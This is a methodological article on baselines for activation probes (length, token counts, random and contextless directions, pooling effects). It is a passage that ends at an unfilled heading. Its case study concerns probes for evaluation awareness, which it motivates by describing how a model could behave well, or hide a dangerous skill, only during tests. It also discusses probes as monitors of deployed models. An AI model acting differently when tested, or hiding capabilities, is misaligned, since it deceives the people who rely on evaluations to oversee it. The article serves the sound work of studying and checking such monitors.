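# Baselines for Activation Probes: Length and Token Heuristics, and Random Control Directions

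## What an activation probe is and why its score needs a baseline

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations and predicts some property of the text the model is processing, such as whether a request is harmful or a statement is true. Researchers use probes to study what information a model carries internally and, increasingly, to monitor deployed models. Google DeepMind has put probes for cyberattack requests into its Gemini models, drawing on experiments described in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). Probes are attractive mainly because they add little computation. The model already computes its activations to answer, so the only extra step is running the probe. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, found that probes matched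 monitors built from medium-sized language models while using roughly a millionth of the computation.

A probe's accuracy is hard to interpret on its own. A probe for harmful requests may do well because the activations carry information about harm, or because the harmful prompts in its dataset differ from the harmless ones in some trivial respect, such as length. A baseline is a simpler predictor scored on the same prompts, and its score indicates how much of the probe's accuracy such a trivial difference could explain.

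### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a long list of numbers. Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts: an attention module, which moves information between token positions, and a small feed-forward network (an MLP), which transforms each position separately. Neither part overwrites the list. Each adds its output to what is already there, so that, leaving aside some rescaling, the list for a token after layer ℓ is

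h_ℓ = h_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + … + (a_ℓ + m_ℓ),

where h_0 represents the token itself, and a_k and m_k are the outputs of the attention module and the MLP in layer k. This running sum is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, describe it as the channel through which all the components exchange information, which is why most probes take their input from it.

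An activation is the vector of numbers that a model computes for one token at one layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, each activation has 4,096 numbers. A 50-token prompt in a model with 80 layers yields 4,000 activations, and whoever builds a probe has to choose which to read.

### How a linear probe scores a prompt

Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced this sense of the word "probe" in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer of an image-recognition network. They compared these probes to thermometers placed at many points in a machine, because a probe takes a reading without changing the network.

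A linear probe consists of a direction w, which is a vector as long as the activation, and an offset b. Its score for an activation x is

s = w·x + b.

The dot product w·x multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results, so a linear probe reduces the thousands of numbers in x to a single score. Geometrically, the score measures how far x lies along w. Moving x at right angles to w leaves the score unchanged, as Tsatsos (2026) points out in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*.

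Applying the probe to each token gives a score for every token, but the label usually belongs to the whole prompt. A pooling rule reduces the per-token values to a single one. The most common rule is the mean, which Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) used in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* for a probe that separates test prompts from ordinary use. With a linear probe, averaging the activations and then scoring the average gives the same result as scoring every token and then averaging the scores. Other rules take the maximum, the last token, or a weighted average whose weights the probe learns.

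A mean dilutes a short harmful passage in a long prompt. A maximum detects that passage, but a single odd token anywhere in the text can also raise it. McKenzie and colleagues found that reading only the last token consistently worked badly for their task, where the evidence was spread across the whole conversation. Which single token the probe reads can also change the result. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), a probe's accuracy rose from about 93% to 99.2% when it read the last token of the content instead of the line break that ended every prompt.

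### Two ways of finding the direction

The simplest way to obtain w is to subtract the mean activation of the negative prompts from that of the positive prompts: w = μ₊ − μ₋. This is called the difference-of-means direction, and it requires no optimisation. Logistic regression, the main alternative, adjusts w and b so that the predicted probabilities fit the labels of the individual training examples as well as possible, so it uses more information than the two averages.

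Logistic regression and the difference of means can give different directions even on clean data. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), a study of how language models represent true and false statements, describes when this happens, and a toy case with two coordinates illustrates it. Let s be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. Let n be an unrelated feature, such as the formality of the wording, that varies widely within both classes. Suppose the model adds s to the first coordinate and n to both, so that the activation is (s + n, n). Averaging cancels n, so the difference of means is (2, 0), which lies along the axis that carries truth. But scores along that direction equal 2(s + n), so the variation in n blurs them. Logistic regression will settle close to the direction (1, −1), where the score is (s + n) − n = s and the classes separate perfectly. Logistic regression is the better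 classifier here, but the difference of means is the better guide to where the model stores the feature.

The difference of means can be corrected by multiplying it by the inverse of Σ, the covariance matrix of the coordinates within each class, which gives w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋). Logistic regression finds this same direction if it has unlimited data and the classes vary in the same way around their means.

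The gap between the methods depends on the task. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) compares all three at predicting which instruction Llama-3.1-8B follows when two conflict. At each method's best layer, accuracy averaged over the two outcomes was 0.81 for the plain difference of means, 0.92 for logistic regression and 0.97 for the corrected version. On medical questions in several writing styles, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) finds little difference between logistic regression and the plain difference of means, except in one style, where the difference of means did better in all four models. Both methods will use any difference between the two classes, whether or not it is the property the researcher meant to detect.

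### AUROC and d′

Turning scores into decisions requires a threshold, and accuracy depends on that threshold. AUROC is the usual summary that avoids choosing one. It is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate across all possible thresholds. Austin and Steyerberg (2012) explain in *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model* that AUROC is also the share of all possible pairs of one positive and one negative example in which the positive example has the higher score.

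Suppose a probe scores three harmful prompts at 2.1, 1.4 and 0.3, and three harmless prompts at 0.8, −0.2 and −1.0. Of the nine pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt, eight are in the right order. The exception is the harmful prompt at 0.3, which scores below the harmless prompt at 0.8. The AUROC is therefore 8/9, or 0.89. Perfect separation gives 1, and scores unrelated to the labels give 0.5 on average. A value below 0.5 means the probe orders the classes backwards, and reversing the sign of w turns an AUROC of 0.2 into one of 0.8.

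A second measure, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the mean scores of the two classes in units of their common standard deviation. If the scores in both classes follow Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions with standard deviation σ, the two measures carry the same information. Draw one positive and one negative score at random. Their difference is also Gaussian, with mean d′σ and standard deviation σ√2, and the pair is in the right order whenever the difference exceeds zero. The probability of that is

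AUROC = Φ(d′/√2),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. A d′ of 0.5 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.64, a d′ of 1 to 0.76, and a d′ of 2 to 0.92. For the six scores above, d′ is about 1.55 and the formula gives 0.86, close to the 0.89 from counting pairs.

The formula is also reasonably accurate for data that are only roughly Gaussian. Austin and Steyerberg tested it on 9,298 heart-attack patients, using age alone to predict death within 30 days. The version that lets the two groups differ in spread gave 0.760, and the observed value was 0.759. In their simulations, the formula was less accurate when the distributions were more skewed.

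Riesthuis, Otgaar and Bücken (2025), in *Ready to ROC?*, advise against judging an AUROC by rules of thumb, such as 0.7 to 0.8 being acceptable and 0.8 to 0.9 good, because they ignore the context of the study. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks, "Is that a high/low number? What should we compare it to?"

### How a confound produces a high score

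The comparison matters most when the data contain a confound, which is a property that varies with the property of interest, so that a classifier can succeed by using either. Suppose harmful prompts in a dataset average 60 tokens and harmless ones 30, with a standard deviation of 20 in each class. The difference in length gives a d′ of 1.5. If the lengths are roughly Gaussian, counting tokens yields an AUROC of about 0.86 without measuring harm at all.

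A probe trained on this dataset can pick up prompt length. The difference of means includes everything that differs on average between the two classes, so if the activations reflect length at all, part of w will point along length. Max pooling can add to the effect. If every token's score were an independent draw from the same standard Gaussian, the maximum would average about 1.5 over 10 tokens and about 2.5 over 100, so longer prompts would score higher even with nothing in them to detect. Scores of neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the real effect will differ in size. Testing on held-out prompts from the same dataset will not reveal this, because the harmful ones are longer there too.

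Real datasets have this problem. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), prompt length alone predicts, with an AUROC of 0.657, whether the code a model then writes will pass or fail.

### Four questions that a high score leaves open

A small test set can produce a high score by luck. A probe's scores can rank three positive and three negative prompts in 20 different orders of class, all equally likely if the scores are unrelated to the labels. Two of the 20 give an AUROC of 8/9 or better, so a useless probe would do at least as well as the worked example one time in ten. The usual remedy is a confidence interval, and Riesthuis and colleagues recommend checking that its lower end stays above 0.5. The test prompts must also be new to the probe. With 4,096 weights and a few hundred training prompts, a linear probe can usually fit any labels,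 and Alain and Bengio warned that such overfitting makes the measurement meaningless. Choosing the best of 80 layers by test score also lets luck raise the result, so *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) selects the layer and token position on separate validation data and uses the test set only once. Retraining the probe on shuffled labels further checks how much it can achieve by fitting alone.

A probe's score can be statistically solid even if it depends little on the particular direction that training found. If the activations of the two classes form clusters far apart, many directions will separate them to some extent. To test whether almost any direction would do as well, researchers draw random control directions from a Gaussian distribution matched to the trained probe's statistics and score them at the same layer with the same pooling. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property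 of Its Prompt*, argues that such controls suit difference-of-means probes built on one dataset and applied unchanged to another. Since these probes are never fitted to the data used to score them, the researcher's main freedom is in how to construct the direction.

Beating random directions doesn't rule out a confound. A probe that responded only to prompt length could beat them comfortably, because the direction that tracks length is not a random one. Length is a surface property, meaning one that a program can compute from the text without understanding it. To check whether a probe reads such a property, we can compare it with a classifier that has no access to activations but is trained for the same labels and scored on the same prompts. A heuristic classifier uses one or a few surface properties, such as length or the number of special characters. A text-only classifier uses counts of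 words or characters, which give it many more cues. Tsatsos considers this comparison necessary for any new probe that detects harmful requests, since the two classes use visibly different vocabularies in most such datasets.

A probe that beats all of these baselines shows only that the information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues note that an activation can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. Baselines cannot detect this, because they compare predictors and do not test the model's computation. A researcher can test it by removing the activation's component along w, or adding more of it, and observing whether the model's output changes. If the output changes, the model probably uses the information, provided that the edit disturbed nothing else. An unchanged output is weaker evidence that the model does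 not use it, since the same information may also be held elsewhere in the model. A claim about how the model reaches its answers requires evidence that the model uses the information, but an alarm for harmful requests can work well without it.

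## One study that used all the baselines: probes for evaluation awareness

In their poster, *Probing and Steering LLM Evaluation Awareness*, Nguyen and colleagues studied a mean-pooled probe for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. A model with this ability could behave well, or hide a dangerous skill, only during tests, which would make safety evaluations misleading. The researchers read the model's activations rather than asking whether it thinks it is in a test. They warn that asking may stop working with more advanced models, and that the question itself adds unwanted signals. They compared their probe with four baselines: a random control direction, prompt length, a count of special characters, and a stripped-down probe they called "contextless".

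### One probe chosen from 480

The model was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 80 layers. Nguyen and colleagues computed a difference-of-means direction from each of six training sets at every layer, which gave 480 probes. One set has 538 questions that ask which of two prompts, a textbook reasoning problem or a real user's request, is more likely to come from a test. Another has 612 true-or-false questions about ordinary facts and doesn't mention testing.

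The best probe came from a set called Simple Contrastive, which has 203 direct yes-or-no questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?" *Hidden Evaluation Awareness*, a blog post that repeats the experiment on Google's Gemma models, explains the procedure. The researcher runs each question through the model twice, once with each answer, reads the activation at the answer token, and subtracts one activation from the other. The probe's direction is the average of these differences.

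Nguyen and colleagues also used a system prompt that told the model to guess whether the text came from testing or deployment. They included this instruction when they built the direction and dropped it when they applied the probe to new prompts. In the Gemma replication, including the instruction when building the direction lowered the AUROC for a 1-billion-parameter model. For a 4-billion-parameter model, it raised the AUROC substantially and moved the best layer from the first to one late in the model.

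To choose among the 480 probes, the group ranked them by AUROC on "stages_oversight", a 400-prompt part of the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), which tests what language models know about themselves and their circumstances. Half of the prompts are requests that users sent to ChatGPT, and half come from three collections of test questions: the general benchmark BIG-Bench, a set of evaluations that Anthropic generated with language models, and WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. The top probe reached an AUROC of 0.816. At the best threshold for these data, it had a sensitivity of 0.69 and a specificity of 0.86, so it flagged about 138 of the 200 test prompts and about 28 of the 200 user requests.

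The same 400 prompts were therefore used both to choose the best probe and to evaluate it, which biases its AUROC upward. The size of this bias can be roughly estimated. If a probe's scores are unrelated to the labels, its AUROC on 200 prompts of each kind varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.029. The best of 480 independent probes like this would have an average AUROC of about 0.59. Probes at neighbouring layers are similar, so the effective number of independent probes is smaller. Chance variation in the prompts can't explain an AUROC of 0.816, but it could raise an uninformative probe's AUROC to about that of the prompt-length baseline.

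One strength of the design is that the question stays the same in each Simple Contrastive pair and only the answer changes, so the two classes hardly differ in length or layout. The direction therefore has little opportunity to pick up those properties from its training data, unlike a probe trained on long harmful prompts and short harmless ones. It also had to transfer from short questions about evaluation to benchmark items and chat requests that look quite different. But a confound can still enter through the SAD prompts, because test items and user requests differ in many ways and the direction needs to line up with only one of those differences to score well.

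### The scores side by side

The table gives the AUROC of each predictor on the SAD prompts. The last column converts it to d′ with the formula for Gaussian scores.

| Predictor | What it uses | AUROC | Equivalent d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen probe | Activations; direction from questions about evaluation | 0.816 | 1.27 |
| Contextless probe | Activations; direction from Yes and No answers alone | 0.682 | 0.67 |
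| Special-character count | Text only | 0.598 | 0.35 |
| Prompt length | Text only | 0.584 | 0.30 |
| Random control direction | Activations; direction without training | 0.517 | 0.06 |

With 400 prompts, a score of 0.517 is indistinguishable from chance. Length and special characters each score about three standard deviations above 0.5, so they carry some information about the label, but both score well below the probe. If these were the only baselines, the probe would look secure.

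### Why the contextless probe is the hardest to beat

The contextless probe uses the difference between Yes and No answers without the questions about evaluation. Its purpose is easiest to see by splitting the chosen probe's direction into two parts:

w = w_answer + w_eval.

Here w_answer is the component that separates a Yes from a No after any question, such as a general representation of agreement, and w_eval is the component specific to saying yes to "are you being tested?". The difference of means contains both, because every positive example in the training set is also a Yes. The contextless probe estimates only w_answer. If it had matched the chosen probe, the questions about evaluation would have contributed nothing.

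The yes-or-no direction reached an AUROC of 0.682. That is 0.182 above chance, or 58% of the chosen probe's 0.316 gain over chance. AUROC doesn't divide into shares, so this doesn't mean that 58% of the probe is a yes-or-no detector. It does mean that a direction built without any evaluation content can perform well above chance on these prompts. A plausible reason is that many test items are multiple-choice questions, some with Yes and No among the options, while user requests rarely are. A direction that responds to answer options would then score test items higher.

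The contextless probe is the hardest baseline to beat because it keeps the activations, the method and the answer words, and removes only the content that is supposed to matter. The other baselines remove much more. A random direction uses nothing that training found, and the two counts don't use the model at all. The relevant gap is therefore the 0.134 between the contextless probe's 0.682 and the chosen probe's 0.816. This gap is probably too large to be sampling error, since a standard approximation gives 95% intervals of about 0.63 to 0.73 for the contextless probe and 0.77 to 0.86 for the chosen one. However, those intervals ignore the selection among 480 probes, and the comparison is fair only if the contextless probe's layer was also chosen for the best result.

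Noël found something similar in later studies that scored probes on the same 400 prompts. A direction he built to carry no information about evaluation still reproduced a substantial fraction of each published score.

The contextless result appears only in the first version of the paper, titled *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. In the revised version, the strongest reported baseline is therefore 0.598, and the probe leads by 0.218, compared with 0.134 in the original. According to both abstracts, the results nonetheless suggest that current models internally represent the difference between testing and deployment. The group's poster does list baselines among the study's limitations.

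### Details that the paper leaves open

Nguyen and colleagues don't state how many random directions they used to get the figure of 0.517. If they used only one, the result could be due to chance. Even with a hundred, they would need to report the spread as well as the average to show how often a random direction approaches 0.6 or 0.7. The random control also may not have had the same 480 attempts as the trained probes.

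They also don't specify which tokens or characters they included in the two counts. A count of special characters that includes line breaks and brackets would vary with the layout of a multiple-choice question, while one limited to symbols such as "#" or "@" mostly would not. They report a p-value without naming the test. This matters because it is much easier for a probe to beat chance than to beat prompt length on the same prompts, and only the second result supports a claim that the probe detects something more than length.

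Small omissions like these can change a result substantially. Noël tried to reconstruct the scoring procedure that later studies of evaluation awareness use, and found that their descriptions leave several choices open: which layers to include when picking the top score, whether to drop whitespace tokens and the start-of-text token, whether to truncate long prompts, and which convention to use for line breaks. He ran 12 versions, all consistent with the published description. These choices accounted for 27.5% of the variance in the scores, more than any other single factor he measured and over ten times as much as the choice of model.

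The baselines also matter for later work that builds on the original study's method. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) applies the Simple Contrastive questions and the SAD prompts to 15 models with between 0.27 and 70 billion parameters, and concludes that evaluation awareness grows with model size according to a power law. It includes none of the four baselines. Length and character counts depend almost entirely on the text, so the original figures of 0.584 and 0.598 would change only slightly with each model's tokenizer. The random and contextless controls would have to be rerun on every model. They would also need the scaling study's scoring rule, which measures how far AUROC is from 0.5 in either direction, so a random direction could no longer score below chance.

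### What the classified prompts looked like

Nguyen and colleagues also read the prompts their probe had classified. Those it classed as tests were often more structured, and those it classed as deployment were slightly shorter. Some of its errors fit the same pattern. The ordinary requests it mistook for tests included short programming exercises, such as one asking for the three least common values in a list of numbers. The group noted that these resemble questions from mathematics benchmarks.

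Such an error has two possible explanations. The model may represent "this looks like a benchmark question", and the exercise does look like one, in which case the probe is working and the dataset's label is wrong. Or the probe may respond to brackets, digits and terse instructions, which benchmark questions happen to contain. The examples fit both explanations equally well.

The group's further checks have the same problem. They applied the probe to three more benchmarks, including grade-school mathematics problems and the very hard questions in Humanity's Last Exam, and to two collections of ordinary prompts. All the prompts within each collection have the same label, so any style they share can lead to a correct classification, even if it is unrelated to testing. WildChat, one of the two collections of ordinary prompts, is also the source of the user requests in the SAD data, so it isn't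 fully independent of that data.

The paper's most practical result is that the probe classed 77.8% of the prompts in a group of deception tests associated with the safety organisation Apollo Research as test-like. The paper interprets this as a sign that current safety evaluations already appear artificial to the model. But if the probe mostly detects structure, the figure shows only that these evaluations are structured like tests, which a person could establish without access to activations.

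### The argument in premises

From the comparison with their baselines, Nguyen and colleagues infer that the probe has found "meaningful evaluation awareness features". The inference needs the following premises, some of which they leave unstated:

1. The chosen probe separates test prompts from deployment prompts in the SAD data, with an AUROC of 0.816.
2. This score is not a product of having tried 480 probes on the same 400 prompts.
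3. A random control direction stays near chance, so the separation depends on the particular direction that training found.
4. Prompt length and special characters separate the prompts less well than the probe does, so the probe reads something beyond them.
5. No other difference between the two groups of prompts, such as layout, vocabulary or subject matter, accounts for the rest of the score.
6. What the probe reads is the model's own distinction between tests and ordinary use, and not merely information in the activations from which an outsider could work out the label.

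Given the calculation above, selection probably doesn't explain most of the measured score. The near-chance result for random directions is less reliable the fewer directions were drawn.

The probe scores higher than length or special-character count alone, but it may still use both, because a probe can combine several weak cues. If the cues are independent and their scores are Gaussian, the squares of their d′ values add up. Length and special characters combined would then have a d′ of about 0.46, or an AUROC of 0.63. That is far below the probe's 0.816, so these two properties can't explain the result even together. Reaching the probe's score would take about fifteen independent cues of similar strength, or a few stronger ones.

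The argument depends mostly on the claim that no other difference explains the score. The contextless probe is the best reason not to assume this, because it shows that at least one direction built without any evaluation content beats both counts. Layout is the obvious candidate for what such a direction picks up. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) varies format and context separately at matched prompt length and finds that probes of this kind are highly sensitive to format.

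The last premise concerns what the model does with the information, which no baseline can test. The study's steering experiments changed the model's behaviour using features from a sparse autoencoder (a separate network that breaks activations into many components), so they don't test the probe's own direction.

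## Prompt length as a classifier

Prompt length is the easiest baseline to compute because it needs only the texts and their labels. It did only slightly better than chance on the evaluation-awareness prompts, but it does far better on some other datasets. A probe's score can depend on length in several ways, some of which come from the pooling rule.

### The length heuristic

For a prompt of T tokens, the length heuristic gives the score

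s = g·T,

where g is +1 if the positive prompts in the training data are longer on average and −1 if they are shorter. It has no other parameters and uses no activations. The researcher computes its AUROC on the same test prompts as the probe's. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, replacing T with its logarithm changes nothing. Two prompts of equal length count as half a correct pair.

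The sign, which determines whether longer or shorter prompts are scored as positive, has to come from the training data. A researcher who picks it after seeing the test results can never get an AUROC below 0.5, so a useless heuristic will look slightly informative. With the sign fixed in advance, a test AUROC of 0.3 means that the relationship between length and label is reversed in the test data. This is worth reporting because a probe that relies on length would make errors on the same prompts.

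T can also be the number of characters. Character counts are the same for every model, while token counts match the units the probe pools over. The two can rank prompts differently because code and many non-English languages take more tokens per character than English prose. Either count should cover the text the model receives after any truncation. A fixed system prompt adds the same amount to every count, so it doesn't change the ranking.

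### When length needs a fitted curve

The simple score works only if one class tends to be longer than the other. Suppose both classes average 100 tokens, but the standard deviation is 10 for the positive prompts and 30 for the negative ones. The negative prompts are then often very short or very long, and g·T has an AUROC of 0.5. Yet a classifier that scores prompts by how close they are to 100 tokens does well. If the lengths are Gaussian, its AUROC is

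(2/π)·arctan(30/10) ≈ 0.80.

A logistic regression on T and T² can learn this kind of curve, and so can a shallow decision tree. Both have parameters to fit, so they need held-out data just as a probe does. Plotting the lengths of the two classes usually shows whether a nonlinear baseline is necessary. Such a baseline matters even for linear probes, because a model may represent position with many coordinates that rise and fall at different points in the text, and a weighted sum of those coordinates can follow a curve.

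### Where the baseline comes from

The first studies of length in this area treated it as something to predict. In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) trained classifiers to recover a sentence's length from the single vector a network had produced for it.

Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single vector*, built ten tasks that classify sentences of 5 to 28 words by properties such as the tense of the main verb or the depth of the parse tree. One of their baselines was a linear classifier with sentence length as its only feature. It scored 100% on predicting length itself. On tense it scored 56.5%, compared with 50% for always guessing the most common class, and on identifying the sentence's top-level phrases it scored 9.3%, compared with 5%. On the other seven tasks it was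 within a percentage point of always guessing the most common class.

Those low scores resulted partly from careful design. Longer sentences tend to have deeper parse trees, so Conneau and colleagues sampled sentences to remove this correlation, and the low baseline scores confirmed that the sampling had worked. Many probe datasets for language models instead combine existing collections, such as benchmark questions and user requests, without matching their lengths.

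### Position information and maximum pooling

A length difference in the data affects a probe only if the probe's score varies with length. This can happen through token position, because transformers need information about token order and their activations can carry it. If a token's projection onto the probe's direction rises by c with each position, then in a prompt of T tokens, position adds cT to the score at the last token and c(T + 1)/2 to the mean score over all tokens. Real activations may not change linearly with position, but any steady trend has a similar effect.

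A probe that reads only the last token can still pick up on prompt length. Conneau and colleagues used the final state of recurrent networks trained to translate to predict which of six length bands a sentence belonged to, with 82% to 84% accuracy. These networks predate current language models, but they show that a single vector can retain length without any pooling.

Maximum pooling is another way prompt length can affect a probe's score. In the earlier example with independent Gaussian scores, the average maximum rises from 2.5 over 100 tokens to about 4.9 over a million. Kramár and colleagues saw a large effect of this kind when they trained probes on short prompts and kept the thresholds fixed. Their long harmless prompts were ordinary coding requests surrounded by code repositories, averaging more than 900,000 tokens. A probe that adds up the maxima of 20 separate scores flagged 1.12%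 of short harmless prompts and 82.14% of long ones. Some of the increase may come from passages in the added code that resemble an attack.

Their mean-pooled linear probe failed in the opposite direction, missing 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of long ones, where the surrounding code diluted the harmful request. When the probe instead took the maximum over weighted averages of ten-token windows, it missed 3.03% of the long attacks, and false alarms rose only from 0.7% to 1.23%.

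### Mean pooling and the first token

Mean pooling seems to remove length, since it divides by the number of tokens. But it introduces length if one token always contributes a very large value. Let A be the first token's projection onto the probe's direction, and m the average projection of the other T − 1 tokens. The pooled score is

s = (A + (T − 1)m)/T = m + (A − m)/T.

The first term reflects the rest of the text, and the second shrinks as the prompt gets longer. If A is 100 and m is 0, the score is 100/T. A 50-token prompt then scores 2.0 and a 200-token prompt scores 0.5, even though neither contains anything for the probe to detect. If m varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5, this gap of 1.5 corresponds to a d′ of 3, and the probe separates prompts of these two lengths with an AUROC of about 0.98. The effect is smaller in longer texts, where the score only falls from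 0.1 at 1,000 tokens to 0.05 at 2,000. If A is negative, longer prompts score higher.

Many language models have first tokens like this. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that a few coordinates at a few tokens are far larger than all the others. In LLaMA2-7B the largest is about 2,000, roughly 10,000 times the median magnitude. These values appear suddenly at an early layer and stay nearly constant through most of the middle layers, where researchers often place probes. They also barely depend on the input. In LLaMA2-13B, where only the first token has them, the largest coordinate averaged −1,277.5 over 100 texts, with a standard deviation of 14.6.

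If the other tokens contribute little to that coordinate, its mean is about −25.6 over 50 tokens and about −6.4 over 200. Both are large compared with the model's median magnitude of 0.4.

The effect on the score depends on the weight the probe gives this coordinate. A difference-of-means direction built from mean-pooled activations gives it a large weight whenever the training classes differ in length. If every positive prompt has 50 tokens and every negative prompt has 200, the weight is about −19.2, and this coordinate alone adds about 367 to the gap between the two classes' mean scores. If each of the model's other 5,119 coordinates differed by 0.1 between the classes, together they would add only about 51. Standardising the coordinates before fitting reduces the imbalance, but this coordinate still varies with 1/T.

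Later work has found the same pattern in newer models. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traced it in Qwen3-4B to one layer, where the first token's activation becomes hundreds or thousands of times larger than those of other tokens. The effect hardly depends on which token comes first, since 31,887 of the 32,000 tokens in Llama 2 7B's vocabulary trigger it in that position (*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, 2026). *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports the effect in models that replace part of standard attention with a variant that needs less compute, again most often at the first token.

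The usual remedy is to leave the first token out of the average. Noël drops the special start-of-text token before pooling. But which tokens need to be dropped depends on the model. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) finds that Gemma-7B and two Gemma 2 models have massive activations only when the input includes a start-of-text token. Qwen3-4B has no such token, and its massive activations fall on whatever token comes first, so the researcher has to drop the first position instead. In some models, including LLaMA2-70B, punctuation and line breaks have massive activations too, so the score still depends on how often those tokens occur after the first token is dropped.

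### Other effects of averaging

Mean pooling can rescale a probe's scores by length even without a massive first token. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied probes that judge whether a claim is true from a contrast pair, meaning the same claim followed once by Yes and once by No. Each activation depends only on its own token and the ones before it, so the two versions have identical activations everywhere except at the final answer. Averaging each version over its L tokens and subtracting gives

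(h_Yes − h_No)/L,

where h_Yes and h_No are the activations at the answer token. Mean pooling therefore gives the last-token difference divided by length. Gorbett and colleagues confirmed this on 5,030 short factual statements.

The division matters when a probe moves between datasets. The median prompt had 17 to 20 tokens for the factual statements and about 195 for film reviews, so averaging shrinks the same difference at the answer token roughly ten times more in the reviews. A threshold that suits one dataset won't suit the other. Length can change a probe's decisions considerably while barely changing its rankings. When the researchers switched from mean pooling to the last token, the share of factual statements that their difference-of-means probe classified as true fell from 66% to 55%. The average AUROC across datasets rose by only 0.022, and for logistic regression it didn't change.

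Averaging also makes the scores of long prompts less variable. Adi and colleagues found that a plain average of word vectors predicted a sentence's length band with 45% to 65% accuracy, against 20% for guessing the most common band. Replacing every word with a random one lowered the accuracy only slightly, so word choice was not the main reason. As a sentence gets longer, its average vector moves closer to the overall mean and becomes shorter. If a probe's token scores are independent with a standard deviation of 2, their average has a standard deviation of 0.5 over 16 tokens and 0.2 over 100. With an alarm threshold 1 above the mean, about 2.3% of 16-token prompts exceed it by chance, and practically no 100-token prompts do.

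### Length controls in a study of source credibility

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, studied how language models weigh conflicting estimates from several sources in a workplace chat. One of their probes separates chats in which an analyst describes a suitable statistical method from chats in which the analyst uses technical jargon from an unrelated framework. It is a difference-of-means probe that reads the last prompt token, without pooling. They trained it in one of three domains (venture capital, marketing or public health) and tested it in another. At layer 8 of OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model, AUROC averaged 0.92 across the six train-test pairs.

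The chats with unsuitable methods were shorter in all three domains, so Pradhan and Goley tested length alone as a classifier. They then fitted a linear regression to predict length from the activations, removed the resulting direction, and rebuilt the probe. Each probe score in the table is the average for the two probes trained in the other domains.

| Test domain | Mean tokens (unsuitable / suitable method) | Length alone | Probe | Probe without length direction |
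|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venture capital | 379 / 384 | 0.485 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Marketing | 418 / 444 | 0.853 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Public health | 438 / 479 | 0.939 | 0.94 | 0.75 |

In public health, the probe does no better than counting tokens. The 41-token difference, though small for prompts of around 460 tokens, produces a high AUROC because the templated chats otherwise vary little in length. Their standard deviation is about 19 tokens if the lengths are Gaussian. A length difference should be judged against this spread rather than the length of the prompt.

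For venture capital, length performs at chance but the probe still reaches 0.83, which is the best evidence that the probe detects something in addition to length.

Removing the length direction lowers the overall average from 0.92 to 0.79. Almost all of the loss is in marketing and public health, where length was informative, which suggests that the probe had been using length in those domains. The average in venture capital is stable, but the probe trained on marketing improved there from 0.84 to 0.91, while the one trained on public health fell from 0.83 to 0.73.

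Pradhan and Goley conclude that the activations contain substantial information beyond length. The venture capital result supports this, but the removal test is harder to interpret. It removes only one direction, so a nonlinear relationship with length could remain. It could also remove more than length. The unsuitable methods always came with shorter prompts, so the direction that predicts length may include part of the difference between the methods.

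### What weak and strong length baselines imply

If length alone scores close to 0.5 on a dataset, a simple tendency for one class to be longer can't explain a high probe score on the same prompts. Length may still predict the class within subsets, because the effects can cancel if positive prompts are longer in one half of the data and shorter in the other. Computing the baseline separately for each source or domain reveals this, as it did for the three domains above.

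A weak length baseline also doesn't rule out other surface differences between the classes. On the 400 evaluation-awareness prompts, Noël obtained an AUROC of 0.595 from length, close to the figure that Nguyen and colleagues reported, and 0.993 from a text-only classifier that used 725 word features. On a second dataset, of harmful and harmless instructions, length reached 0.799 and word features again reached 0.993. Even when the length baseline is weak, a fixed threshold may still fail on prompts much longer than those in the test set.

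When the length baseline is strong, a probe's score on that dataset doesn't show whether the probe reads length or the intended property. Even a probe that scores below the baseline may contain some information independent of length. To find out, the researcher needs prompts matched for length, or a test of what the probe adds once length is known. One such test uses residualisation, which subtracts the part of each activation coordinate that length predicts.

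Length is sometimes related to the property being probed. In the code-correctness study, where length alone did better than chance, longer prompts may describe harder programming problems. Length would then be a legitimate predictor of failure, and a probe that used it could still give useful warnings. But the probe's accuracy would be weak evidence that the model represents whether its own code will work.

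## Special tokens, punctuation and word counts as classifiers

Two classes matched for length can still differ in other countable properties, such as the special tokens that software adds around a message or the words in the message. Any of these may separate the classes well enough to explain a probe's score.

### Where the cues come from

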